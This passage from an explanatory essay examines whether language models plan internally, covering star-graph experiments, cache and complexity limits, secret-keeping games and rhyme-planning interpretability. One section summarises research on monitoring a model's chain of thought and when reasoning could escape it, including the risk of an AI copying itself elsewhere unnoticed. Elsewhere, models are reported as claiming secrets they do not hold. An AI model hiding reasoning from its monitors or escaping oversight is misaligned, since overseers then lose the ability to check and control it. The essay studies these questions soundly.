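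Bachmann and Nagarajan trained each model on 200,000 graphs, and none did better than guessing. GPT-2 Large, already trained on ordinary text, reached 49% with two arms and 19% with five. Mamba, which has a different architecture, did no better, so the transformer design does not explain the failure. To check that the models had learned the shortcut, the researchers gave them a random first step away from the centre. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models then followed that arm to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the target.

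When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large on only the first step of the answer, which removed the shortcut, it still did no better than chance. The first decision is therefore hard to learn from its own training signal, even when the shortcut can't interfere. The shortcut does harm by removing the signal that the other tokens would otherwise provide.

### Remedies for the star-graph failure

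Two changes to the training made a large difference. In the first, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the answer that the model sees during training with meaningless dummy tokens, so that it had to predict every step from the question alone. In the second, they left the training method as it was but asked for the route in reverse order. These are GPT-2 Large's success rates, with the centre counted as part of each arm:

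| Graph | Ordinary training | Answer hidden | Answer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms of 20 | 49.2% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 5 arms of 5 | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 arms of 5 | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 arms of 5 | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

Reversal works because only one connection leads into each point, so every step is a single look-up. But a model that writes 3, 8, 4, 7 before giving its answer has put its plan in text, so its success is not evidence of internal planning. Hiding the answer during training is more relevant to that question. As Bachmann and Nagarajan note, a model trained that way must work out the whole route in its activations before it produces the first step. Their results show that GPT-2 Large can learn to do this over short arms, and that the training method had been preventing it. But hiding the answer does not work reliably.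 It failed on the longest arms and the largest number of arms, and the smaller models nearly always failed with it.

A gentler change is to train the model to predict several tokens at once. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added extra outputs during training so that the model predicted one or more tokens beyond the next. After training, the model doesn't use these outputs and still writes one token at a time. On graphs with two arms of length five, ordinary training stayed at 50% accuracy however much data it had. Predicting just one extra token raised this to 100% with half a million examples.

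Huang and colleagues explain the improvement with a simplified two-layer network and arms of length three. Under ordinary training, this network fails even on these short arms, which Bachmann and Nagarajan treat as an easy exception. When the network must also predict one extra token, the first layer gets its own clean training signal and learns to attend to the target. The second layer then learns to find the point that leads to the target. A larger standard transformer showed the same pattern of working backward from the target.

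Ordinary training can do worse than multi-token training even when the shortcut is unavailable. Huang and colleagues also tested graphs that branch at every point, where a model can't get the answer just by following the previous step. Ordinary training improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token training was still better in most settings. On a number puzzle called Countdown, predicting seven tokens at once raised accuracy only from 60% to 65%. On a logic problem, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, it raised accuracy from 10% to 87%.

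*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that the large models DeepSeek-V3 and Ling-V2 use multi-token prediction in training, though DeepSeek-V3 predicts only a few tokens ahead. "Next-token prediction" therefore no longer exactly describes how every leading model learns.

Models can learn the star graph task without a new training objective. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) confirmed that small transformers fail under ordinary training even on a graph of nine points. But they could learn the task when the list gave each arm's connections in order from the centre outwards, even with other arms' connections mixed in. They could also learn it when Frydenlund hid or replaced some tokens of the correct answer during training. In the longer example, hiding 7 and 4 means the model has to find 8 by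 working back one step from 3, which is practice for working back two steps to 4 and three to 7.

Frydenlund concludes that the original claim about next-token training is unfounded, or at least extremely limited. "Extremely limited" seems fair, because the failure is real but disappears after changes that keep next-token prediction in place. However, each remedy worked less well as the graphs grew, and Frydenlund did not try to show that any of them would scale.

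Bachmann and Nagarajan admit that it is unclear how much this matters for ordinary text, and they did not test very large models. Their example is a story in which the hero's friend seems to turn traitor but later turns out to be a double agent. An author must invent the secret before writing the betrayal, but a model in training sees the betrayal first, so it can deduce the explanation and may never learn to prepare for it. They conjecture that such a model would write arbitrary twists and then improvise reasons for them, but they have not tested this.

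Planning is probably easier to learn from stories than from star graphs. Nothing in a star graph makes 7 look slightly more promising than 2, but an early chapter usually contains hints about what comes later, and a model that picks up only some of them will still predict a little better. Rhyming verse also requires a writer to choose a later word before the earlier ones, and Claude 3.5 Haiku evidently learned to do that. But as a commercial chatbot, Claude has also had other kinds of training, so the example doesn't show that next-token prediction alone was enough.

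There is some evidence of a milder problem in open-ended writing. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses puns as its model, because the writer of a pun has to think of the ending first. Someone who asks what kind of shoes spies wear must already have "sneakers" in mind. In one of the paper's tasks, a model learns an invented set of family ties and must then name two siblings followed by their parent, in combinations it has not seen. This is easiest if the model chooses the parent first, even though the parent comes last. A two-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family produced fewer original and valid answers, and repeated more of its training data, with ordinary next-token training than when it was trained with the answer hidden. The model had to plan only two tokens ahead. Still, its performance was mediocre, whereas models trained on the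 star graph learned nothing useful about the decision. Nagarajan and colleagues describe their result as inefficient use of data rather than an impossibility.

### Longer windows and rewards for outcomes

The limited context window is now a much weaker reason to expect models to be short-sighted. A text of 64 tokens has about 2,000 links between a position and a later prediction, while a text of 100,000 tokens has about five billion, the longest of which span a whole novel or a sizeable software project. If a detail on the first page helps to predict the last chapter, training can reward the model for keeping it.

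Next-token training can teach a model to look far ahead only if distant dependencies are common enough in its training texts to learn from, and most of what helps to predict a word is usually close by. Developers also often do most of the training on shorter texts and lengthen the context window towards the end, so models often get little practice with dependencies that span the full window. A week of an agent's work can fill many windows, and no training signal passes between them unless developers train on the whole task.

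Reinforcement learning does just that, at least for tasks short enough to run many times over. Developers of recent reasoning models and agents use it after next-token training. The model writes a complete response y₁, …, y_T to a question x, or works through a complete task, and a program or a judge gives the result a score R. A correct proof might score 1 and an incorrect one 0. The aim is to raise the average score, and in the simplest version each attempt changes the parameters in the direction of

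R · (∇ log P(y₁ | x) + ∇ log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ∇ log P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}))

Here ∇ log P is the change in the parameters that would make a token more likely. In practice, developers usually subtract an average score from R, so that training makes the tokens in below-average attempts less likely. The model chose all of these tokens itself, and the same score applies to the first and the last. If an agent makes a sensible decision at the beginning and the program it is writing passes its tests 50,000 tokens later, that decision becomes more likely. This kind of training therefore rewards preparation, because it credits early decisions for later results, which next-token training never does.

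Bachmann and Nagarajan were unconvinced that this solves their problem. They point out that each term in the formula is still an ordinary next-token gradient, applied to the model's own answer. They also doubt that a model that cannot plan at all would ever find a good plan for the score to reward. The first objection is weaker, because the weight R changes what the model learns from the sum as a whole. The second is more serious, because a model that almost never succeeds at a task gets almost no signal from it. Even a model that sometimes succeeds gets only a single number for thousands of tokens, and needs many attempts to learn which ones mattered.

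On a star graph with two arms, a model that guesses earns a reward half the time. But a reward for the answer 5, 7, 3 only confirms that 7 was the right first step, and training on the first step alone had already failed, so reinforcement learning on bare answers might well fail too. If the model is allowed to write before it answers, though, some attempts could trace the route backwards in the text, and those would succeed far more often than guesses. Training would then reinforce written plans. Because the reward depends only on the result, it would reinforce an internal plan just as much if the model had one that worked.

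## What a model carries from one token to the next

Training can reinforce an internal plan only if the network has somewhere to keep it. Transformers retain more than text between one step and the next, so the sceptic's second premise, that a model retains only text, is wrong if taken literally. A more careful version of the premise is right, but it rules out much less.

### From layer 10 to later positions

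For example, a model with 36 layers might read "Lisbon is in Portugal", again with one word per token. If layer 10 at "Lisbon" produces a pattern of activations that represents Portugal, layer 11 computes a key and a value from this pattern, and the software stores both in the cache. Attention in layer 11 can then read them at "is", at "in" and at every later position in the context window, even 50,000 tokens further on. The stored key and value don't fade with distance, though the model must have learned to pick them out from thousands of others.

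Layers 1 to 10 at "is" cannot read the pattern, because attention in each layer uses the output of the layer below, and the pattern at "Lisbon" did not exist before layer 10. Suppose layer 11 at "in" uses the pattern to work out that the local language is Portuguese. Only layers 12 and above can use that result. Each further step that builds on the last one takes place at least one layer higher. After layer 36, the steps can continue only if the program picks an output token and feeds it into layer 1 at the next position.

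The cache holds far more information than the written token. A token chosen from 100,000 options conveys at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. If each key and each value has 1,024 numbers, the 36 layers store 2 × 36 × 1,024 = 73,728 numbers for that token. At 16 bits per number, that is about 1.2 million bits. Much of this is probably redundant or concerns the immediate prediction, but the rest leaves plenty of room for a plan.

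The length of the chain of computation is a much tighter limit. When the model reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens, it runs each of its 36 layers at 1,000 positions. Most of that work happens in parallel, and the longest chain in which each layer depends on the one before is 36 layers. If the model then writes 500 tokens, the chain behind the last of them can be up to 36 × 500 = 18,000 layers long, because each token carries something from the top of the network back to the bottom. LeCun complained that a model uses a fixed amount of computation on each token. His complaint would be stronger if it were about the length of the chain, since a longer prompt gives the model more computation but not a longer chain.

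A model also cannot edit what it has stored. The activations at "Lisbon" depend only on the text up to that word, so they stay the same whatever comes later. To revise a plan, the model has to compute a new version at a later position and then attend more to that version than to the old one. If the new version builds on the old one, it must also be at least one layer higher. A plan from layer 10 could go through at most 26 such revisions before the layers ran out, unless the model recomputed the current plan from the text.

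### The same text gives the same activations

With the weights fixed, the activations at position t are a function of the tokens so far:

activations at t = F(x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

Nothing in F is random. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, point out that the only random step is the program's choice of a token, which then becomes part of the text. If someone deleted the cache and ran the model on the same text again, it would compute the same keys and values, apart from tiny rounding differences.

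Companies that run chatbots rely on the model being able to recompute its cache from the text. Their software usually frees the cache after each request. It can reuse stored results later only if the new text begins exactly the same way and the request reaches the same machine. Otherwise the model recomputes everything, and the user notices a short delay at most.

The cache therefore stores only the results of earlier computation, all of which are determined by the text and the weights. The second premise is correct about this much. But a plan can survive the loss of every activation if the model can work it out again. A traveller who forgets everything overnight could recover a plan in the same way, by keeping a full diary and reasoning from it in exactly the same way each morning. If the traveller decides on Monday morning to take the train to Paris, they will reach the same decision on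 Tuesday, even if the diary doesn't mention the train, unless something that happened on Monday changes the decision.

But if the traveller tosses a coin to choose between two equally good hotels and doesn't write down the result, the choice is lost by morning. A transformer can't make a hidden random choice like this, because its only random step is choosing each token.

Kocakir and Ugurdag go a little further and conclude that a decision leaves no trace in the hardware unless the model writes it down. That is true of a random decision, but a decision that follows from the text does leave a trace, as the pattern for Portugal does.

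Most plans follow from a goal and the circumstances, so this limit seldom affects them. Arbitrary choices also tend to appear in the text quickly, as when a traveller books one of the hotels and then writes about the booking. The limit matters when an arbitrary choice has to stay hidden and still determine what the model does later, as in games with a secret.

### "Think of a number and do not tell me"

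Suppose a user asks a model to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, and the model replies that it has one. Its activations may represent a number. For example, the request might always produce a representation of 7, which later positions could read from the cache. But the number cannot be 7 in one conversation and 4 in another if both have the same text.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models this way. Each conversation contained the request, a standard reply in which the model confirmed that it had thought of a number, and one question, such as "Is the number you're thinking of 4?" They asked about each of the ten numbers 200 times, always in a new conversation. If a model has settled on a number and answers honestly, the probabilities of a yes must satisfy

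P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

The total was below 0.05 for 11 of the 17 models. These models answered "no" to almost every number, presumably because any single guess is likely to be wrong.

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o came close to the right total, with 1.085. Its answer was yes for 7 in 60.5% of trials, for 6 in 20% and for 8 in 12.5%. The conversations were identical up to the question, so any number in the model's activations would have been the same every time. The yes rate should then have been close to 100% for that number and close to zero for the others, whereas a group of people who had each thought of a number might well produce the observed figures. GPT-4o's answers apparently depended on how likely the suggested number was to have been picked. The total also changed with the range, from 2.18 for numbers up to 3 to 0.08 for numbers up to 20.

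Models that reason before answering did no better as a group. DeepSeek-R1 reached a total of 0.64 and OpenAI's o3-mini about 0.2. This is unsurprising because the conversation already contained the reply claiming to have a number, so the models had no chance to write one down before the question came.

Hidden reasoning made a large difference in another test, based on a magic trick. The model has to think of four numbers and repeat them, so that 3, 8, 5, 2 becomes 3, 8, 5, 2, 3, 8, 5, 2. It then moves some of them around and sets one aside. The moves ensure that the last number in the row equals the one set aside, and the remaining steps remove all the others. Finally, the model has to name both numbers, which should match. Without a chain of thought, nine of the eleven models with results succeeded in fewer than 6% of trials. With one, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 trials and o3-mini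 in 145, but OpenAI's newer o4-mini succeeded in only 54.

Huang and colleagues regard this success as a workaround, because the reasoning tokens hold what the activations could not. They are probably right, since a reasoning model can invent four numbers at the end of the conversation and carry out the whole routine in writing, even if it had none when it first claimed to have them.

Their third test is less convincing. A model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about whether it was heavier, longer or harder than other objects. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games, after about 75 questions on average. Huang and colleagues blame the lack of a hidden object. But when they told GPT-4o the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, it still contradicted itself in 145 games. So most of the failures must have had other causes, such as mistakes in comparing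 objects.

### Hangman and other games with a secret

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, prove that in such games, a host with only the public conversation to go on cannot guarantee answers that fit one fixed secret while the conversation leaves more than one secret possible. In Hangman, the host chooses a secret word and shows where each correctly guessed letter occurs. Suppose that "jazz" and "fizz" both fit the game so far and the player guesses "a". The correct reply depends on the word, but this host has the same probability of giving each reply whichever word is the secret, so it cannot guarantee the correct reply in both cases.

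The proof assumes that the secret could have been either word after the same conversation. If a model's weights always lead it to "jazz" after a given opening, the secret could not have been "fizz". Such a model could answer correctly throughout, and the player would still have to guess the word. The word could vary between conversations if it depended on the player's exact phrasing. The theorem therefore rules out a freely chosen secret, but not one that the text and weights determine.

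Baldelli and colleagues tested for both kinds. After four turns, they copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its secret word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word that fitted the game so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the others. All branches shared the same text up to the split, and therefore the same activations, so a word fixed by that text would have been available in every branch.

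They also tried a game in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness. Both games used open-weight reasoning models from OpenAI and Alibaba, with 50 runs per condition. In one condition the researchers discarded the model's hidden chain of thought after each turn, and in another they kept it in the model's input. These are the pass rates:

| Model | Hangman, reasoning discarded | Hangman, reasoning kept | Illness, reasoning discarded | Illness, reasoning kept |
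|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 2% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 26% | 54% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 12% | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 14% | 82% |

The smallest gain was Qwen3 32B's in the illness game, where it had a strong tendency to give the illness away. A short private note that the model updated each turn could work as well as the full chain of thought and took up about a tenth of the space.

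The low scores without hidden reasoning suggest that the models had not settled on a word in their activations, even though the theorem allows them to settle on a predictable one. GPT-OSS 20B usually rejected every word, including the one it had revealed, while GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several words in Hangman. A model may still have favoured one word and confirmed the others only because it tends to agree with the user. Researchers would have to examine and change the model's activations to find out.

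Consistent answers would not prove that a model has a secret either. Kocakir and Ugurdag studied a game in which the host thinks of a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many are correct but in the wrong place. A host with no number can stay consistent by randomly picking, for each guess, a number that still fits all its earlier answers and replying as if that number were the secret. In simulations, these games lasted 5.92 guesses on average, the same as games with an honest host. Kocakir and Ugurdag cite an earlier argument by Shanahan and colleagues, who used the game of 20 Questions to suggest that a chatbot is more like a superposition of many characters than one character that has made a choice.

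Playing like this is hard, because the host has to check every reply against the whole game. A host that did so on 95% of turns and ignored the history on the rest would still contradict itself in 12% of games. In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against ChatGPT's voice mode, which said each time that it had chosen a number. It contradicted itself in all five, between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility, but when the player guessed that number, ChatGPT said that only two digits were in the right place. These games are a small sample from one account, but they agree with the results for Hangman.

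Hidden reasoning solves the problem only if it is still in the model's input on the next turn. Many products discard it, but OpenAI lets developers keep it, and newer Claude models keep it by default. A secret stored in the reasoning is hidden from the player, but the model has still written it down.

Huang and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that language models are "reactive post-hoc solvers rather than proactive planners". Their number game requires an arbitrary choice that nothing in the text supports, and plans rarely depend on such a choice. When Claude 3.5 Haiku prepared "rabbit" as a rhyme, the first line of the couplet had already narrowed the options, and the model could use attention to read the result from the cache for the rest of the second line.

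### Tracking a sequence of swaps

The sceptic's third premise is that dynamic planning needs many steps of computation as well as retained state. Complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much computation a problem requires, has exact results on this.

Suppose five cups of different colours stand in a row. Someone swaps the first and second cups, then the second and fifth, then the first and third, and so on for a thousand swaps. The task is to give the final order. A person needs very little memory to do this, since there are only 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, but they have to go through the swaps one at a time.

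A transformer that copied the person's method would need at least one layer per swap, so 36 layers could handle at most 36 swaps. A transformer can handle many more by working in parallel. Two neighbouring swaps amount to a single rearrangement, so the network can combine the first and second swaps while it combines the third and fourth, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds are enough for a thousand swaps, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The number of rounds still grows slowly with the number of swaps, while the number of layers stays the same.

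Some problems have a shortcut that needs no extra rounds. You can tell whether a light is on after a thousand flicks of a switch by checking whether the number of flicks is even. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) notes that shortcuts of fixed depth exist for a class of such problems. The class includes rearrangements of four cups but not of five, for which nobody has found another fixed-depth method.

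A theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal explains why a transformer probably can't find one either. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), they proved that circuits in a very restricted class, TC⁰, can compute anything a transformer computes in one forward pass. A circuit is a network of simple logical operations. TC⁰ circuits have the same depth however long the input is, and their size grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Their permitted operations are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which checks whether more than half of its inputs are true.

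Tracking five items is one of the hardest problems in a larger class called NC¹, whose circuits can grow deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. If a circuit family in TC⁰ could track five items at every length, TC⁰ could solve every problem in NC¹. Complexity theorists generally believe that it can't. If they are right, every transformer with a fixed number of layers will get some sequences of swaps wrong once the sequences are long enough. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* still described the belief as a conjecture in November 2026.

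Trained models can fail long before they reach their theoretical limits. In *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), transformers with two and six layers tracked five items correctly in at most 14.4% of sequences of 40 rearrangements, although their training had included sequences of that length. No transformer, including a variant that repeated its layers once for every rearrangement, got any sequence of 100 or more rearrangements right.

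### Recurrent networks and chains of thought

A recurrent network, the main type of language model before transformers, keeps a state and updates it at each token:

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here sₜ is the state after token t, and it depends on both the previous state and the new token. After a thousand tokens, the state has been through a thousand successive updates. The chain of computation grows with the text even if the network writes nothing, so a network with one state for each of the 120 orders could track the cups indefinitely. This is roughly the ongoing, updatable state that Newport says language models lack.

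Recurrent networks are harder to train in parallel because each state depends on the previous one, whereas a transformer can process every position of a training text at once. Merrill and Sabharwal think any architecture parallel enough for training on a massive scale will probably have limits similar to the transformer's. Mamba and other state-space models fit this prediction. They update a state from token to token, but in a form that allows parallel training, and theorists have placed them, like transformers, in the complexity class TC⁰.

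A recurrent network also has to fit everything it may need later into a state of fixed size, while a transformer can use every earlier token in its window. A network that could track the cups in principle may not learn to do so in training. In *The Lagrangian Brain*, an LSTM, a widely used type of recurrent network, became less accurate as the sequences grew longer.

A chain of thought gives a transformer a similar loop, in which the written text serves as the recurrent state. The model can write the new order of the cups after every swap, such as "red, green, blue, white, black". Each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so producing it takes a fixed amount of work.

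Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that this lifts the limit. If the number of written steps grows in proportion to the length of the input, a transformer can solve any problem that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, including the five cups. With no limit on the number of steps, it can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. As *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains, the proofs typically use the written tokens to record the machine's state and memory, and the transformer carries out the machine's steps one at a time.

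### What the theorems assume and leave open

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) lists the conditions under which the limit on a single forward pass holds. The number of layers must be fixed, the context must grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, and each number in the network must use at most a constant multiple of log n bits. Ordinary transformers satisfy these conditions. For a text of 100,000 tokens, log₂ n is about 17, close to the 16 bits per number that many models use.

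Precision matters because a number with unlimited digits could store an unlimited amount of information. An earlier proof relied on unlimited precision to show that transformers can compute anything a general-purpose computer can, and *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) notes that the proof doesn't apply to models with fixed precision. Adding digits wouldn't realistically avoid the limit, because *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends it to levels of precision far beyond anything practical.

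The theorems show that a fixed network must fail at some length, but not whether that length is forty swaps or a million. If combining neighbouring rearrangements takes two layers per round, a model with 36 layers has room for 18 rounds. That would be enough for 2¹⁸ swaps, or about 260,000, which is more than many context windows can hold. The architecture therefore does not prevent a large model from tracking the cups through any text it is likely to see. Only measurements of unwritten steps can show whether a model learns such a method in training.

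The theorems also concern exact answers to every possible input. A planner often needs less, because a rough idea of where each option leads may be enough to choose a good first move. A model that memorized a suitable plan in training doesn't need to work through the steps.

### What has to pass through written text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information in a transformer can get from a higher layer to a lower one only through written tokens, so any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the chain of thought. They conclude that when a task is hard enough, the text must contain information that the model uses in its reasoning, and people monitoring the model for safety can look for it there.

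The architecture requires only that the information pass through written tokens, which could be in the answer or the chain of thought and may not be understandable to people. Korbak and colleagues expect the text to be readable by default because models learn to write from human language, but they warn that further reinforcement learning could make it less readable. The requirement itself would be weaker in models with recurrent depth, which pass a token's activations through the same layers several times before writing anything.

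Even in an ordinary transformer, the argument applies to the number of dependent steps, not to how long a plan lasts. A model may need only a few layers to work out from the text that it intends to reach Paris by Friday. It can work this out again at every token, or read the earlier result from the cache, as long as the relevant text stays in the context window. A simple goal could therefore last through a very long task without the model writing it down.

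Pursuing such a purpose against unexpected obstacles is more likely to require long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think this is probably true of many of the most serious risks, such as an AI system copying itself to another computer unnoticed. But they leave open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning, and they expect some dangerous actions will not, especially as people entrust AI systems with more important tasks.

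## Planning a word before writing it

A transformer's cache could hold a plan that never appears in the text. The best evidence that a model can store one there comes from rhyming couplets, where the second line has to make sense and end on a given sound. A writer who waits until the last word to think about the rhyme may find that nothing fits, so it helps to choose that word first and build the line around it.

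### Claude 3.5 Haiku and the starving rabbit

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a block of artificial neurons that processes one position at a time. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate these blocks in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Like a sparse autoencoder, the transcoder works with features, and it has 30 million of them. The researchers labelled each feature by looking at the passages that activated it most.

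For each prompt, the researchers drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the activation of others in producing the next token. Because the graph describes an imitation of Claude rather than Claude itself, they treated it as a hypothesis. They tested it by changing the corresponding activations in Claude and looking at what the model wrote.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Using the graph, they traced "rabbit" back to the line break after "grab it", where features for the rhyming sound had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the second line began. They had expected Claude to improvise, with sound and meaning combining at the last word to favour "rabbit".

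The planned word shaped the sentence leading up to it. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which drops the comparison as well as the rabbit. This fits the graph for the word "like", in which the "rabbit" features promoted other features that usually come before a comparison.

The researchers also suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features while adding a "green" feature from another poem, testing one token position at a time. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. The planning features were not active at later tokens. Claude apparently worked out the candidates once and retrieved the result through attention at later positions.

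To test this more widely, Lindsey and colleagues inserted "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, it had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted, the line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Both new lines lead sensibly to their last word, although neither rhymes.

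Inserting a target word shows that Claude can write towards a word it would not otherwise have planned. Suppressing a target word is better evidence of what Claude normally does, because it removes a word the model had planned without intervention.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or Claude may not always plan. They also say their method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are the successes. The transcoder doesn't model attention, so the graphs don't explain why later positions attend to the line break. The experiments show that Claude sometimes plans a line, but not how often.

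### A small model that improvises

Claude is proprietary, so outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on it. Nainani and colleagues gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with two billion parameters that anyone can download. Its second line was "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

They then looked for planning features at each word of the line. A planning feature had to encode a later word and affect the words leading up to that word, and they found none. One group of features responded to the sounds in "habit" and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab". The features for "habit" itself affected only the last word. The odd phrase "a crunchy habit" is about what one would expect if the model wrote "a crunchy" first and only then chose a rhyme.

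This search could have missed a plan because it tested only some of the model's features. Testing every feature at every layer and position would take about 40 million trials for a prompt of 100 tokens, so Nainani and colleagues kept only the features that mattered most for the next token, enough to reproduce at least 60% of the model's prediction. This still left 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature, layer and position. They discarded those that did not point to a later token and tested the rest in groups of about 50.

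The same small model did plan in some programming tasks. Of 60 short tasks that it could solve, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised. They could not classify the other 36.

In one of the planned tasks, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each. Python counts from zero, so the correct code refers to the second item as "1". Eight tokens before writing that "1", the model wrote a comma to introduce the sorting instruction, and a feature for "1" was already active. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. However, the earliest such feature was at the word "sorted" in the network's first layer, where the model has done very little computation. That feature may reflect a learned association between sorting and "1" more than a decision about this program.

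Nainani and colleagues also tested the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which has not been trained to follow instructions. It solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. Some of its failures came from bad plans. When asked for a formula, it had features for a "2" from the correct answer and for a minus sign from a wrong one, and it wrote the wrong answer. Suppressing the minus sign produced the correct formula. Instruction training seems to have improved the model's choice between plans it could already form.

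### Rhymes and answers in 23 open models

Maar and colleagues used a simpler method that needs no transcoder. To steer a model from rhyming with "sick" to rhyming with "pain", for example, they took the average activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". They multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the model's activations at a single token and layer. They computed these differences from 85 first lines for each of ten rhyming sounds, then tested them on 20 other lines per sound, generating 50 completions of each line.

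The steering experiment covered 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. In nearly all of them, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without steering. The exceptions were the models worst at rhyming.

Steering also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". When Maar and colleagues had the models complete their second lines again without the first line, every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. The models completed steered lines with the new rhyme about as often as they completed unsteered lines with the original one.

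Subject matter might also explain some of this. Lines that end in "night", "light" and "bright" tend to be about similar things, so a second line on the same subject might end in one of those words without any planning. The average used for steering could capture the subject as well as the sound. The result is still evidence of preparation, but the rates probably overstate how much of that preparation is for the rhyme.

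Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in answers to questions. A model asked to name a large endangered mammal might write "an elephant" or "a whale". Steering it towards "whale" at the end of the question made the model write "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun. The articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models, though steering often failed to produce the intended noun.

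In one of their smaller experiments, Gemma3 27B had to say how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 are lost. The correct continuation of "there" is "are 3". When they steered the model towards the answer 1, it wrote "is" in 93% of attempts and "1" in 58%. The wrong verb alone could not have caused the wrong number, because the model never wrote "1" when they put "is" into the text without steering. The steering had apparently changed a representation of the answer, which in turn affected the verb. Effects this large were exceptional, and steering rarely changed the number in the full set of questions.

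They also traced how Gemma2 9B gets the rhyme into the second line. Each layer has several attention heads, which can read from different earlier positions. Two heads read the last word of the first line and the line break throughout the second line, but they affect the output only at a few points, usually near the end of the line. In four couplets, setting these two heads to the values they had under steering reproduced between 59% and 93% of steering's effect on the next word. The plan therefore passes through stored activations, as it seems to in Claude.

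But the plan was mostly for a sound rather than a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer the models towards a specific word, "night" or "light", they could change its probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. They suggest that larger models may be better at planning specific words.

### "An accountant" and rhymes in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen studied how planning changes with size in five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, which have between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 458 descriptions of professions and objects, including the one for "accountant", and checked whether it continued with the right article, "a" or "an". The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest correctly chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the other two fell in between.

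Smaller models often failed to choose the right article for a noun they could otherwise produce. When the researchers supplied the correct article, models with more than 4 billion parameters usually produced the expected noun. In a similar test with numbers, small models wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". They had done the subtraction, but either after choosing the verb or without using the result to choose it.

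Transcoders showed that features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, even in some models that got the article wrong. Setting these features to zero made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where the model had failed. Boosting random features did not help. There was almost no effect for nouns that take "a", presumably because "a" is the usual choice and doesn't require planning.

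To test whether activating "accountant" raised the score of "an" directly, only because the two words have similar representations, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the "accountant" features again but froze all the model's other features. Most of the effect disappeared, so the plan must have worked mainly through intermediate features, including some that promote "a" or "an".

This ability did not carry over to every similar task. In Spanish, the noun determines whether the article is "el" or "la", but even the largest model chose "la" in fewer than 60% of the cases that required it. The researchers found few planning features, and changing them had little effect. Qwen-3 seems to learn planning one task at a time, depending on how common the task is in training.

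The couplets gave a weaker result. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines and had each model write the second line. The largest model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. The researchers then used transcoders to examine up to 100 successful couplets per model.

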